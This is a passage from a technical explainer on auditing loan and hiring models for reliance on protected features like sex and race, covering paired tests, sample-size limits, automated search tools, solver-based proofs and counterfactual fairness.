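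Testing every combination of feature values makes some separate tests unnecessary. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) define the *causal discrimination score* of a set of features as the share of cases whose decision changes under at least one combination of new values for those features. They prove that adding a feature to the set never lowers the score, because every earlier change is still possible. So if no combination of group, sex and religion changes the decision in any of the cases, changing just one of the three won't either.

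This test also detects the earlier lender's reliance on group and sex. Their effects cancel when both change, but some of the combinations change only one of them.

The shift in the score is worth recording even if the complaint is only about decisions. If incomes in the loan model are evenly spread up to $100,000, changing sex flips only 3 percent of decisions but moves every score by three points, so an auditor who can see the scores will prove reliance with the first pair.

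Audits of systems that rank people need a third measure, the change in rank, because a tiny shift in score can move someone many places when scores are close. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ranked 100 invented candidates and then altered versions of them that signaled, for example, an age or a disability. The changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the tolerances they had set, but the average change in rank was borderline.

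### Choosing the cases

Real applicants suit an auditor who wants to know how many people a feature affects. Rescoring everyone who applied last year gives an exact count for that year. But the audit could miss a model's reliance on sex if nobody applied from the income bands in which sex affects the score.

Generated cases can fill such gaps. Themis, the testing tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, takes a list of the valid values of each feature and draws combinations at random. The resulting flip rate applies to these generated cases, which may be very different from a lender's customers. Themis can also measure the rate on cases the user supplies. A careful audit would use real cases to estimate how often flips occur, and generated ones to look for flips that the real cases missed.

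Combining feature values at random can produce absurd test cases, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Latent Imitator*). Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, keep each feature within the range seen in the data, such as ages from 17 to 90 in the Adult census records. They also try to match each generated case with a real record that differs only in the protected attribute, so that at least one of the pair describes a real person.

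Changing the feature can create an impossible person. The Adult records include a field for family relationship, so if the auditor changes only the sex of a man listed as a husband, he becomes a female husband. A flip in the model's decision would still prove that it relies on sex for that input, but might not be relevant to any real applicant. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes "husband" to "wife" as well. The resulting pair is realistic but differs in two features, either of which could have caused the flip.

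In one of their examples, a hiring program accepts anyone from the top five colleges, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. It accepts an applicant with 13 years of experience from the 16th-ranked college, because 13 − 16 = −3. In the simulated population, one ethnic group attends colleges ranked five places lower, so when the audit changes the applicant's ethnicity, it also moves them to the 21st-ranked college. The result is now −8, and the program rejects them.

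Akash and colleagues found 2,250 such flips among 30,000 simulated applicants. But the program never receives anyone's ethnicity, so these flips show that it relies on college rank, which may be a proxy for ethnicity. To test the effect of sex alone in the census records, an auditor can use people whose relationship field could apply to either sex, such as those listed as unmarried.

### Choosing the new values

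A two-valued feature can only switch to its other value. For a feature such as religion, the auditor should try every value.

Barach's single switch to the advantaged group's values needs only one new score per case and suits an audit of refusals. But it misses people who gain from the bias. A majority man who earns $58,000 gets his loan because of his group and sex, but he already has the advantaged values, so the procedure changes nothing and does not flag him.

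Barach rejects switching everyone to the population average, arguing that it could shift a decision that used no protected information. That can't happen when the auditor rescores the case with the model itself, because a model that doesn't use a feature gives the same score whatever the feature's value. A better objection is that nobody matches the average person, who is 33 percent female in Barach's census data.

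### An audit of hiring decisions

Barach tested the procedure on two public datasets. For the Adult data, a logistic regression used education, working hours, type of employer, sex, race and whether a person was 40 or over to predict whether that person had a high income. Barach treated a prediction of high income as advancing in a hiring process. The second dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, and the favorable outcome was a low-risk rating. Barach trained both models, so the results do not describe any employer's system.

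| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Favorable decisions | 12.8% | 60.5% |
| Decisions that flipped | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Unfavorable decisions that became favorable, as a share of all decisions | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Area under the curve, size of shift | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Area under the curve, group membership | 0.672 | 0.707 |

Nearly every flip on COMPAS helped the person whose features changed, while most flips on Adult hurt them. When people in Adult were given the supposedly advantaged values, about 7.1 percent of all decisions changed from favorable to unfavorable, which is more than half of the decisions that had been favorable.

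Age is the likely reason. American law protects workers aged 40 or over from age discrimination, so the audit treated people under 40 as the advantaged group. But older people tend to earn more, and a model trained to predict income would probably learn to favor them. An auditor should check which values the model favors before choosing a baseline.

Barach's correction experiment reversed the decision for everyone flagged in the Adult data, which raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449. It would also have cut the share of people who advanced from 12.8 to about 6.6 percent, so much of the improvement may have come from rejecting people who had previously advanced.

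The 0.963 for the size of the shift on Adult is weaker evidence than it seems that the audit finds biased decisions, because it follows partly from how Barach defines them. Barach counts a decision as biased if it flips under the audit's own intervention, and the two scores that give the shift also show whether the decision flipped. The test therefore uses one part of the audit's result to predict another, with no independent evidence of discrimination, such as the judgment of a court or an expert.

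The perfect score on COMPAS may follow from arithmetic alone. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 percent. Changing race shifts every Black defendant's weighted sum by the same amount, so the probability changes most for defendants whose sum crosses the middle of the curve. If the decision threshold is 50 percent, the decisions that flip are therefore always those with the largest shifts in probability. This would also explain why the size of the shift worked well on Adult.

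Barach's earlier ratio had an area under the curve of 0.265, so it usually ranked flipped decisions below unflipped ones. A measure that ignored the protected features and ranked decisions only by how close they were to the threshold reached 0.883. Most of the task is therefore finding decisions close to the threshold, and the ratio was bad at that.

Barach also proposes using the size of the shift to decide which cases a person should review. On Adult, reviewing the 1 percent of decisions with the largest shifts would find half of the people who were rejected because of their protected features, but finding 90 percent of them would require reviewing 54 percent of all decisions. Flagging the rejections that turned into approvals works far better, because the auditor already knows which ones they are and they make up 0.90 percent of decisions, or about 130 people.

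The explanations that accompany the flags need checking too. For the candidate whose score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, the audit attributes −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race. These add up to −21.5, but the total shift was −38.1. The individual figures come from a linear approximation, which may not match the model. Changing the three features separately and together, and scoring the candidate again with the model itself, would show how much each one affected the score.

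### One flip and no flips

A single flip in the decision proves that the model relies on the feature. A run of pairs without a flip cannot rule out reliance, as *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes of fairness testing in general, but it can put an upper limit on the flip rate.

Suppose that changing sex flips a share e of the cases in some population. A case drawn at random then has a probability of 1 − e of not flipping, and n independent draws all fail to flip with probability

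(1 − e)ⁿ

If this is at most d, a flip rate of e or higher would have produced at least one flip with probability 1 − d or more. After n pairs without a flip, the auditor can therefore exclude a flip rate of e at confidence 1 − d. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e)

For 95 percent confidence, d is 0.05, so ruling out a flip rate of 1 percent takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 pairs, which rounds up to 299.

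| Flip rate to exclude | Pairs needed at 95% confidence | Pairs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 percent confidence, the number of pairs needed is roughly 3 divided by the flip rate. Yadav and colleagues give the general form, in which the number of random pairs grows as (1/e) · log(1/d), where e is the flip rate and d is 1 minus the confidence level. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra pairs, but each tenfold reduction in the flip rate takes ten times as many.

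A limit of 1 percent may still allow many decisions that depend on sex. If a lender decides 200,000 applications a year, 299 pairs with no flips are compatible with almost 2,000 such decisions a year. If one of the 299 pairs flipped, the rate could be as high as about 1.6 percent.

The limit applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the cases at random. If the lender picked the 300 applications, the auditor could infer nothing about the rest from them. An auditor who tests ten features and wants 95 percent confidence in all ten limits together can use d = 0.005 for each, which raises the number of pairs required from 299 to 528. The same formula works for scores if the auditor counts shifts above a chosen size instead of flips.

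Some testing tools overstate what a clean run shows. Themis stops sampling when its estimated margin of error is small enough, and it calculates the margin as

z · √(p(1 − p)/r)

where p is the flip rate so far, r is the number of cases and z depends on the desired confidence. If no case has flipped, p is zero and so is the margin, however few cases the tool has tried. It then stops at its minimum sample size and reports a flip rate of zero with no error. Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis could "verify" that many programs did not discriminate, but the results support only an upper limit that depends on the number of cases.

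### Cases near the threshold

Testing random cases is an inefficient way to find flips, because most are too far from the threshold for the feature to change the decision. In the loan model with evenly spread incomes, an auditor who sees only decisions needs 99 random pairs for a 95 percent chance of detecting that the lender uses applicants' sex.

The auditor could instead draw only people who earn between $54,000 and $60,000. Changing sex flips the decision for minority applicants in the upper half of this range and for majority applicants in the lower half. Each pair therefore has a 50 percent chance of flipping, and five pairs give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one flip.

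The flip rate is 50 percent among these cases but 3 percent in the whole population, so reporting the first figure as the share of applicants affected would exaggerate the problem almost seventeenfold. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the flip rate by the share of incomes in the range. The range from $54,000 to $60,000 contains 6 percent of incomes, and half of 6 percent is 3 percent. The auditor also needs to test a random sample of the other 94 percent, in case decisions flip there unexpectedly.

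### Automated searches for flips

Software engineers have built tools that look for flips automatically. Galhotra and colleagues ran one of them, Themis, on 20 systems trained on census or credit data, including 12 designed to be fair. One of the 12 was a decision tree built to avoid a gap between men and women. Its gap in favorable decisions was only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing gender flipped the decision in 11.27 percent of the generated cases. The gap was small because flips in opposite directions nearly canceled out. Changing race flipped the decision in 38.40 percent of cases.

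Changing features in combination could flip many more decisions than changing one alone. For one standard classifier, changing race alone flipped the decision in 0.05 percent of cases, but changing race, country of birth or both flipped it in 98.1 percent. Part of that increase arises because a case counts if any combination of new values changes its decision, and the census data list dozens of countries. The auditor should therefore also report the flip rate for each specific change.

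Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, introduced, uses the flips it finds to look for more. (An unrelated toolkit of the same name calculates group fairness measures.) It works in two phases:

1. **Global search.** Draw inputs at random, try every value of the protected feature on each, and keep the inputs that flip.
2. **Local search.** Starting from each of these, raise or lower one other feature by one unit, test for a flip, and repeat from the new input.

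The local search works because most models give similar inputs similar outputs, so the neighbors of an input that flips often flip too. In the most directed version, when a step finds a flip, the tool becomes more likely to change the same feature in the same direction again. Udeshi and colleagues tested the tool on models that predicted income from census data, with gender as the protected feature.

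| Model | Flips among random inputs | Flips among directed inputs | Estimated flips among all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% | 3.86% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% | 8.84% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% | 0.39% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% | 0.33% |

The directed search found flips up to 20 times as often as random testing. Its 70 percent rate for the first model reflects which inputs it tried, since fewer than 4 percent of all possible inputs flip. The last column, which comes from repeated random sampling, is the right one for comparing models. In that column, the model designed to be fair flipped about 12 times as often as the ordinary one.

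Udeshi and colleagues also claim that if Aequitas finds no flip, the model is fair "with high probability". But the random phase supports only the kind of limit derived above, and the local phase starts only after the random phase finds a flip.

Later tools mostly change the search method. According to the overview *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023), CGFT replaces the random first phase with a systematic selection of feature combinations, and KOSEI changes features in sequence instead of at random. For neural networks, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) moves inputs toward the decision boundary using the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each feature. This takes far fewer attempts, but the auditor needs access to the model's internals.

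Xiao and colleagues search near the boundary without that access. They train a generative network to turn lists of random numbers into realistic applicants, then run the model under test on each one. They fit a flat boundary between the lists that led to approval and those that led to refusal, move new lists onto it, and test the applicants generated from points just to either side. On average, this found 9.42 times as many flips as six earlier methods, and its applicants resembled the real data more closely than theirs did.

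Du and Chen first estimate which other feature each protected feature influences most (marital status for age, for example). During the search, the two cases in a pair may differ in both features. At the end, the method looks for a real record that differs from the generated case only in the protected feature, and discards the case if there is none. Adding these steps to six existing search tools improved their results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons.

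These searches return a list of flips, which does not show how many people are affected. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that such methods typically show that discriminatory inputs exist but do not measure whether the disparities between groups are statistically significant. Akash and colleagues make the list more useful by training a decision tree to separate pairs that flip from pairs that do not. In the hiring example, the tree produced 97 rules that covered 98 percent of the flips. One rule, for applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked roughly 15th to 17th, covered 301 flips. An auditor could check how many real applicants fit each rule.

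Nguyen (2024) reviewed 41 testing tools in *From Literature to Practice* and found that most had serious shortcomings in ease of use, documentation and configuration. The basic paired test needs only a short script, so an auditor can start with that and turn to a search tool if changing the feature in random cases never changes the decision.

A search can try every possible input only when there are few enough of them. The smallest dataset that Du and Chen used allows 9.2 million different inputs, which a fast model could score in full. The largest allows 4.13 quadrillion, which would take about 130 years to score at a million inputs per second.

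## Proving that a feature cannot change a decision

An auditor who knows a model's formula can reason from it instead of trying every input. In the loan model, group and sex together add at most six points, so the lender refuses everyone who earns less than $54,000, whatever their group or sex. This proof covers every such person, including people who never applied, whereas testing pairs without finding a flip only puts an upper limit on the flip rate. Software can produce similar proofs for decision trees and some neural networks if the auditor has access to the model's internals.

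### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of the applicant's own feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other values are, and that includes no unnecessary values. It is also called a *prime implicant* or an *abductive explanation*. (Amgoud and Cooper instead use the term for new values that would change the decision.) A decision can have several sufficient reasons, and the table lists all of them for each of the three women in the loan example.

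| Applicant | Sufficient reasons for her refusal |
|---|---|
| P | income of 58, minority and woman |
| Q | income of 55 and minority; income of 55 and woman |
| R | income of 40 |

R's income is enough by itself to determine the decision, because nobody who earns $40,000 can score more than 46. Q's income is not enough, because a majority man who earns the same scores 61. Her income and group together are enough, since a minority man with her income would score 58. Her income and sex together are also enough.

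*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) proves that changing protected features alone can reverse a decision if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature. Changes to group and sex can therefore reverse the refusals of P and Q, but not that of R. The reasons for a decision do not all have to contain the same protected feature, and those for Q's refusal do not.

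The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a decision has a sufficient reason without any protected features. Changing the applicant's protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same.
2. Suppose no change to the protected features would reverse the decision. The unprotected values then fix the decision between them. Removing the unnecessary ones leaves a sufficient reason without any protected features.

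Darwiche and Hirth also prove that a model relies on protected features if a protected feature appears in any sufficient reason for any decision. A decision that does not depend on a protected feature can therefore prove that the model relies on that feature. Suppose the auditor is investigating only sex. Q's refusal does not depend on her sex, because one of the sufficient reasons for it leaves sex out. But the other includes sex, so sex must change the decision for some applicants with her income. Among majority applicants who earn $55,000, the lender approves men and refuses women.

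This theory covers only yes-or-no features, so the auditor has to convert income into questions such as "is it at least $54,000?" The conversion affects what the reasons reveal. With cutoffs at $54,000, $57,000 and $60,000, R's refusal has four sufficient reasons:

- She earns less than $54,000.
- She earns less than $57,000 and belongs to the minority.
- She earns less than $57,000 and is a woman.
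- She earns less than $60,000, belongs to the minority and is a woman.

The first still proves that neither group nor sex affected the decision to refuse her, but the others now prove that the lender's model relies on both. Her exact income did not show this.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that a decision can have an exponential number of sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing them by converting the model into a logical circuit and deriving a single formula that represents them all. Deriving the formula takes time proportional to the circuit's size, although the circuit may be large.

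An incomplete list of sufficient reasons can make a decision appear to depend on a protected feature when it does not. Suppose a lender approves men with a degree and women with a job. For a man with a degree and a job, "man with a degree" is a sufficient reason for approval, and so is "degree and job". Some algorithms may omit the second, because the lender's rule can be stated without it. His approval would then appear to depend on his sex, although the lender would also approve a woman with a degree and a job.

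For one applicant and a few protected features, scoring every combination of those features' values gives the same verdict as a logical proof with less effort. A proof is more useful when the auditor wants an answer for every possible applicant.

### When some combinations are impossible

The theorem assumes that features can take any combination of values. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) examines cases where some combinations are impossible. In one example, a rule approves everyone with exactly one spouse and men with none. If people could have any number of spouses, the only sufficient reason for approving a married man would be that he has one spouse, because the rule would refuse a man with two.

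If nobody can have more than one spouse, being a man also becomes a sufficient reason for approval, since the rule approves men with one spouse and men with none. The married man's approval still does not depend on his sex, because the rule would approve a married woman. But the new reason shows that the rule relies on sex when people are unmarried, since it approves unmarried men and refuses unmarried women.

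In other cases, the constraint changes whether the decision itself depends on a protected feature. Suppose a free training course accepts people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the rule accepts anyone without a job, and the protected feature makes no difference. If we ignore this constraint, the only sufficient reason for accepting someone seems to include not being on leave.

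A decision can also seem to have a legitimate reason when it depends on a feature that should not affect it. For example, an adoption agency might approve a couple if both partners are of the child's race, or if neither is but they are of the same race as each other. When both partners are of the child's race, that match seems to be the reason for approval, and Cooper and Bousdira treat it as legitimate. But partners who both match the child also match each other, so the rule approves all same-race couples and refuses all mixed-race couples.

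The way a program stores data can also create false alarms. Many programs store sex as two yes-or-no columns, one for men and one for women. Suppose a program gives a bonus to men who met their goals and to women who met theirs. If the auditor changes only the first column for a man who met his goals, both columns say "no" and he loses the bonus. To avoid this false alarm, the auditor must require exactly one of the two columns to be "yes".

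Excluding impossible cases may leave some people with no counterpart to compare with. Suppose an employer denies a bonus to all women, and only women can take a three-month parental leave. No man could have the same record as a woman who took that leave. If the unprotected features together always determine the protected one, a model could base every decision on the protected feature and no possible pair would reveal it.

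Cooper and Bousdira therefore judge a decision by its reasons instead of by comparing pairs. They first discard any sufficient reason that covers only some of the cases another one covers, then call the decision fair if at least one remaining reason contains no protected feature. The employer denies the bonus to everyone who took the leave, so having taken it is a sufficient reason. But everyone who took it is a woman, and the reason "woman" covers those cases and more, so they discard the leave as a reason. The decision counts as unfair because only the protected feature remains.

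This test is much harder to compute, and Cooper and Bousdira concede that this makes it difficult to apply. Checking for possible pairs takes one call to a *SAT solver*, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. For a whole model, the two tests agree if no constraint links a protected feature to an unprotected one, so an auditor should look for such links before choosing a test. Causal links, which make some combinations unlikely rather than impossible, need other methods.

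### Searching every possible input at once

To check a whole model, the auditor gives a solver two copies of it. Both copies receive the same values for every feature except the protected ones, and the solver looks for a pair of inputs for which the copies make different decisions. It either finds such a pair or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

In the loan model, let b be an applicant's income plus any points for group. Sex changes the decision if

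b + 3 ≥ 60 and b < 60

Any b that is at least 57 and below 60 satisfies both conditions, so the solver might return a minority man and a minority woman who each earn $58,000. If the formula gave men no extra points, the conditions would be b ≥ 60 and b < 60. No b satisfies both, which proves that sex never changes a decision.

Many existing tools prove *robustness*, meaning that small changes to one input do not change the model's decision. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) points out that this is not enough, because a protected feature must not affect the decision for any input.

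### Decision trees and ensembles

A single decision tree is easy to check. Each path ends in a leaf with a decision, so a program can check every pair of leaves with opposite decisions to see whether the same values of the unprotected features could lead to both. A tree with 500 leaves has fewer than 125,000 such pairs.

Lenders often use *ensembles*, which add up the outputs of many trees. Ten trees with 16 leaves each allow up to 1.1 trillion combinations of leaves. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding out whether a protected feature can change an ensemble's decision is NP-hard, even if each tree has only one split. In the paper's construction, each tree but one adds a whole number to the score if the case has a certain feature. The protected feature always moves the score by one point, through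 the last tree, but this changes the decision only if the other numbers add up to exactly a given total. Working out whether any selection of numbers does so is a standard NP-hard problem.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real ensembles can be much easier. Varshney and colleagues built a tool, SViM, that translates the trees into linear equations and inequalities with yes-or-no variables. SViM solved all 1,290 test problems, each about one feature of an ensemble that makes two-way decisions, on a single processor core within the one-hour limit. Two earlier methods ran out of time on 205 and 153 of them. Varshney and colleagues mention "up to 800 trees of depth 8" in their abstract, but they tested no ensemble with both 800 trees and a depth of 8. The 800-tree ensembles had an average depth of 4 or 5, and those with a depth of 8 had 60 trees.

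The tests also covered only confident reversals, in which one case clears the threshold by a set margin and the other misses it by the same margin. A proof that no such pair exists still allows flips close to the threshold. In the loan model, if the auditor required a margin of two points on each side, the solver would correctly find no such pair, because changing sex moves the score by only three points and a reversal would need at least four. An audit for reliance should set the margin to zero.

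Solvers often return unrealistic pairs, so SViM can also search for pairs that resemble the data. This reduced the pairs' average distance to the nearest real record from 0.57 to 0.17. Part of the method excludes regions that contain no data, so if the search finds no pair, the proof does not cover those regions.

Counting how often a feature matters is harder than finding one pair of inputs that shows it does. A tree ensemble divides the input space into a finite number of regions and gives every input in a region the same score. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that estimates the number of regions where changing the protected feature can move the score by more than a chosen amount. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, more than twice as many as the next-best tool.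 It solved fewer than half of the problems for ensembles with more than 400 split thresholds.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a feature to matter in at most 1 percent of the input space. But a region of that space may contain thousands of applicants or none, so this percentage does not measure how many people the feature affects. The tests also allowed a feature to cross only one of its thresholds at a time. That is enough for a two-valued feature such as sex, but it would miss the effect of changing someone's age from 25 to 60 if the model splits age at several points in that range.

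### Neural networks

*Fairify* (2022) introduced a solver-based method for neural networks and tested it on 25 of them. The method divides the input space into blocks, simplifies the network for each block and then searches for two inputs that differ only in the feature but get different decisions. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *FairQuant* that the method works only for networks with up to about 100 neurons.

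Their own tool calculates with ranges of inputs instead of individual ones. In their example, a network scores job applicants on an interview grade from 1 to 5, gender and up to five years of experience, and accepts those who score above zero. For the block of applicants with a grade of 4 or 5, the tool calculates that every woman scores between 1.49 and 2.65 and every man between 1.0 and 2.36. The network therefore accepts all of them, so gender makes no difference in this block, which covers 12 of the 30 possible combinations of grade and experience. If the ranges do not show whether gender matters in a block, the tool splits the block in two and tries again.

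Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks, with a 30-minute limit for each. The percentages in the table are shares of all possible inputs, with every combination of values counted equally.

| Data and protected feature | Input features | Neurons | Time | Proved not to flip | Proved to flip | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 6 | 10,000 | 101 seconds | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 300 | 71 seconds | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
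| German credit, age | 20 | 124 | 1 second | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 200 | 8 minutes | 24.8% | 0% | 75.2% |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 128 | 4 minutes | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The tool settled every input for a network with 10,000 neurons, but left four-fifths undecided for one with 128. The "proved to flip" column counts only blocks in which every pair flips, so a network with a zero there can still have pairs that flip. The tool found individual pairs that flip in each of the 32 networks, so all of them relied on the protected feature. If it has found such a pair in a block, it usually stops splitting the block after a set number of cuts and leaves the rest undecided. More cuts would settle more inputs but take longer.

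Methods that use ranges can raise false alarms, because the calculated range may be wider than the true one. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend running any reported pair of inputs through the network to check that the decision really changes. Proofs remain valid, because if the wider ranges rule out a flip, the true ones do too. Fukuda and colleagues describe comparing two runs of a network as much less explored than ordinary robustness.

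Other tools produce proofs for one person at a time. *NNV3* (2026) reports that for 87 to 89 percent of the people tested from the Adult data, its software proved that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the network's decision. Each proof took less than a second. If the attribute has only two values, scoring the person once with each value would give the same information. The proofs are more useful when other features may also vary slightly, because there are then too many cases to try.

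### What a proof covers

A solver's proof applies only to the inputs the auditor described. If the auditor stated that all incomes were at least $60,000, the solver would prove that sex never changes a decision by the lender's formula, because everyone in that range gets a loan. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) adds that its tool can rule out flips only if the description of the model and its inputs is exact and the search is exhaustive. An audit report should therefore state the range of every feature and list every combination the auditor excluded.

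The proof applies only to one version of the model and may not hold after retraining. Even that version may differ slightly from the copy in the solver. Naik and colleagues, for example, kept only three decimal places of each tree's output in their tests. An auditor can compare the copy's decisions with a sample of the lender's real ones, which would also catch a lender that submitted a different model for checking.

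A proof about decisions does not cover scores, which other companies may also use. The auditor can instead have the solver search for pairs whose scores differ by any amount.

If a model fails the check, the developer has to change it. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes how to train networks that are provably fair from the start. Deleting the protected feature from the model's inputs is simpler and also guarantees that no pair of inputs can differ in that feature alone. But the model can still use a proxy such as district, and a proof about group does not cover proxies.

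## Testing for reliance through correlated features

Suppose the lender drops group and sex from its formula and rewards a proxy, postcode, instead:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 3 if the postcode is in the north

At every income level, 90 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority live in the north. The model now passes every direct test for reliance on group, but postcodes add an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points to the majority's scores and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points to the minority's, so the groups' average scores differ by 1.8 points at equal incomes.

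P lives in the south, so she still scores 58 and the lender refuses her. A paired test on postcode would show that a northern address would raise her score to 61, but not whether she would have got the loan as a member of the majority, because that depends on where she would have lived in that case.

### Changing the person instead of the field

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. In this imagined case, everything that group membership affects, such as the person's address, changes too. Predicting these changes requires a *causal model*, which consists of the observed features, unobserved background factors and an equation for how each feature arises. A *causal graph* shows the same model as arrows from causes to effects.

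Let A be the protected attribute, X the other features, U the background factors and Ŷ the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and recalculating whatever depends on it. Both sides start from the same person's actual data, x and a.

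For P, suppose that a number U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, represents everything other than group membership that determines where a person lives. Majority members live in the north if their U is below 0.9, and minority members do if theirs is below 0.3.

1. **Infer the background factors.** P belongs to the minority and lives in the south, so her U is somewhere between 0.3 and 1.
2. **Change the attribute.** Make her a member of the majority and leave U alone.
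3. **Predict again.** She now lives in the north if her U is below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.6/0.7, or 86 percent. In that case she scores 61 and gets the loan.

The lender's model is therefore not counterfactually fair to P. The calculation kept her income at $58,000, which assumes that group has no effect on pay. An auditor who can run the model can determine exactly how its decision depends on P's features, so the only uncertainty is how those features would change if her group were different.

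Counterfactual fairness and a direct paired test can give different results for the same model. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. Aggressive drivers and members of one race both prefer red cars, but members of that race are no more aggressive than anyone else. In the simplest version, the preference for red cars is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and the accident rate equals U. A model that uses only X charges members of that race more. A model that uses both X and A can learn to predict X − A, which equals U, so it is counterfactually fair. A paired test that changed race and held the car preference fixed would show that the fair model relies on race and the unfair one does not. Both results are correct because the two methods test different questions, so auditors have to state which one they tested.

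Kusner and colleagues also applied their definition to a survey of 21,790 American law students. They fitted a causal model in which race, sex and a hidden factor called knowledge produce a student's grades and entrance exam score. Changing race in that model shifted the predictions of an ordinary regression, though somewhat less when the regression left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted links from sex to grades and exam scores were weak. Their fair predictors had typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the regression that included race and sex. They generated the test cases from the fitted causal model, so the findings about race and sex depend on that model being accurate.

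### Allowing some routes and blocking others

Under counterfactual fairness, group membership must not affect the decision, directly or indirectly. If a minority applicant would have earned $4,000 more as a member of the majority, even a lender that scored only income would fail the test. *SPARC* (2024) calls this standard overly restrictive where the attribute legitimately influences the outcome the model predicts.

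*Path-specific* versions block only the routes that someone has judged unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) treats the route through choice of department as fair, so the remaining test is for any direct effect of sex on the decision.

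In a linear model, the effect along a route is the product of its links. Belonging to the majority raises the chance of a northern postcode by 0.6, so for the lender:

- group → postcode → score: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points
- group → income → score: 4 × 1 = 4 points

An auditor who accepts the income route reports 1.8 points instead of 5.8. Routes can also share links. Suppose living in the north raises a person's income by $2,000 because the better jobs are nearby. A third route then runs from group through postcode and income to the score, and it adds 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 points. Chiappa and Gillam would count this route as unfair if the link from group to postcode is unfair, even though the link from income to the score is fair. The auditor would then report 3 points.

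The simplest correction in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) subtracts the unfair effect from the prediction. Chiappa and Gillam instead recalculate each affected feature as it would have been without the unfair link, and keep whatever is particular to the individual. An auditor can run these corrected features through the lender's model and count the decisions that change. But the auditor cannot calculate the effect along some routes from data alone. If unrecorded family wealth influences both where people live and what they earn, the auditor cannot tell how much of the $2,000 is due to the address.

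*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes a narrower test that changes the proxy rather than the protected attribute. A model is free of *proxy discrimination* if setting everyone's postcode to north or to south gives the same distribution of scores. The result can differ from that of an ordinary paired test, which changes only the postcode, because changing where someone lives may also change other features. Suppose the model adds 3 points for a northern postcode and a tenth of a point for each $1,000 of home value, and a northern address adds $20,000 to the value of the same house. The paired test finds an effect of 3 points, but the full effect is 5 because the higher home value adds another 2. To pass, the lender would have to subtract 2 points for a northern postcode instead of adding 3.

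### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, turn the question about P into two percentages. For group membership in the loan example, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** the probability that a minority applicant whom the lender refused would have been approved as a member of the majority.
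- **Necessity:** the probability that a majority applicant whom the lender approved would have been refused as a member of the minority.

Their software, LEWIS, estimates both from past decisions and a causal graph, without the equations that Kusner and colleagues need. For exact values it also assumes *monotonicity*, which here means that moving someone into the majority never turns an approval into a refusal. If nothing else influences both group and postcode, the scores are then simple comparisons of rates. Among applicants who earn $58,000, the lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so

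sufficiency = (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 86 percent

necessity = (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 67 percent

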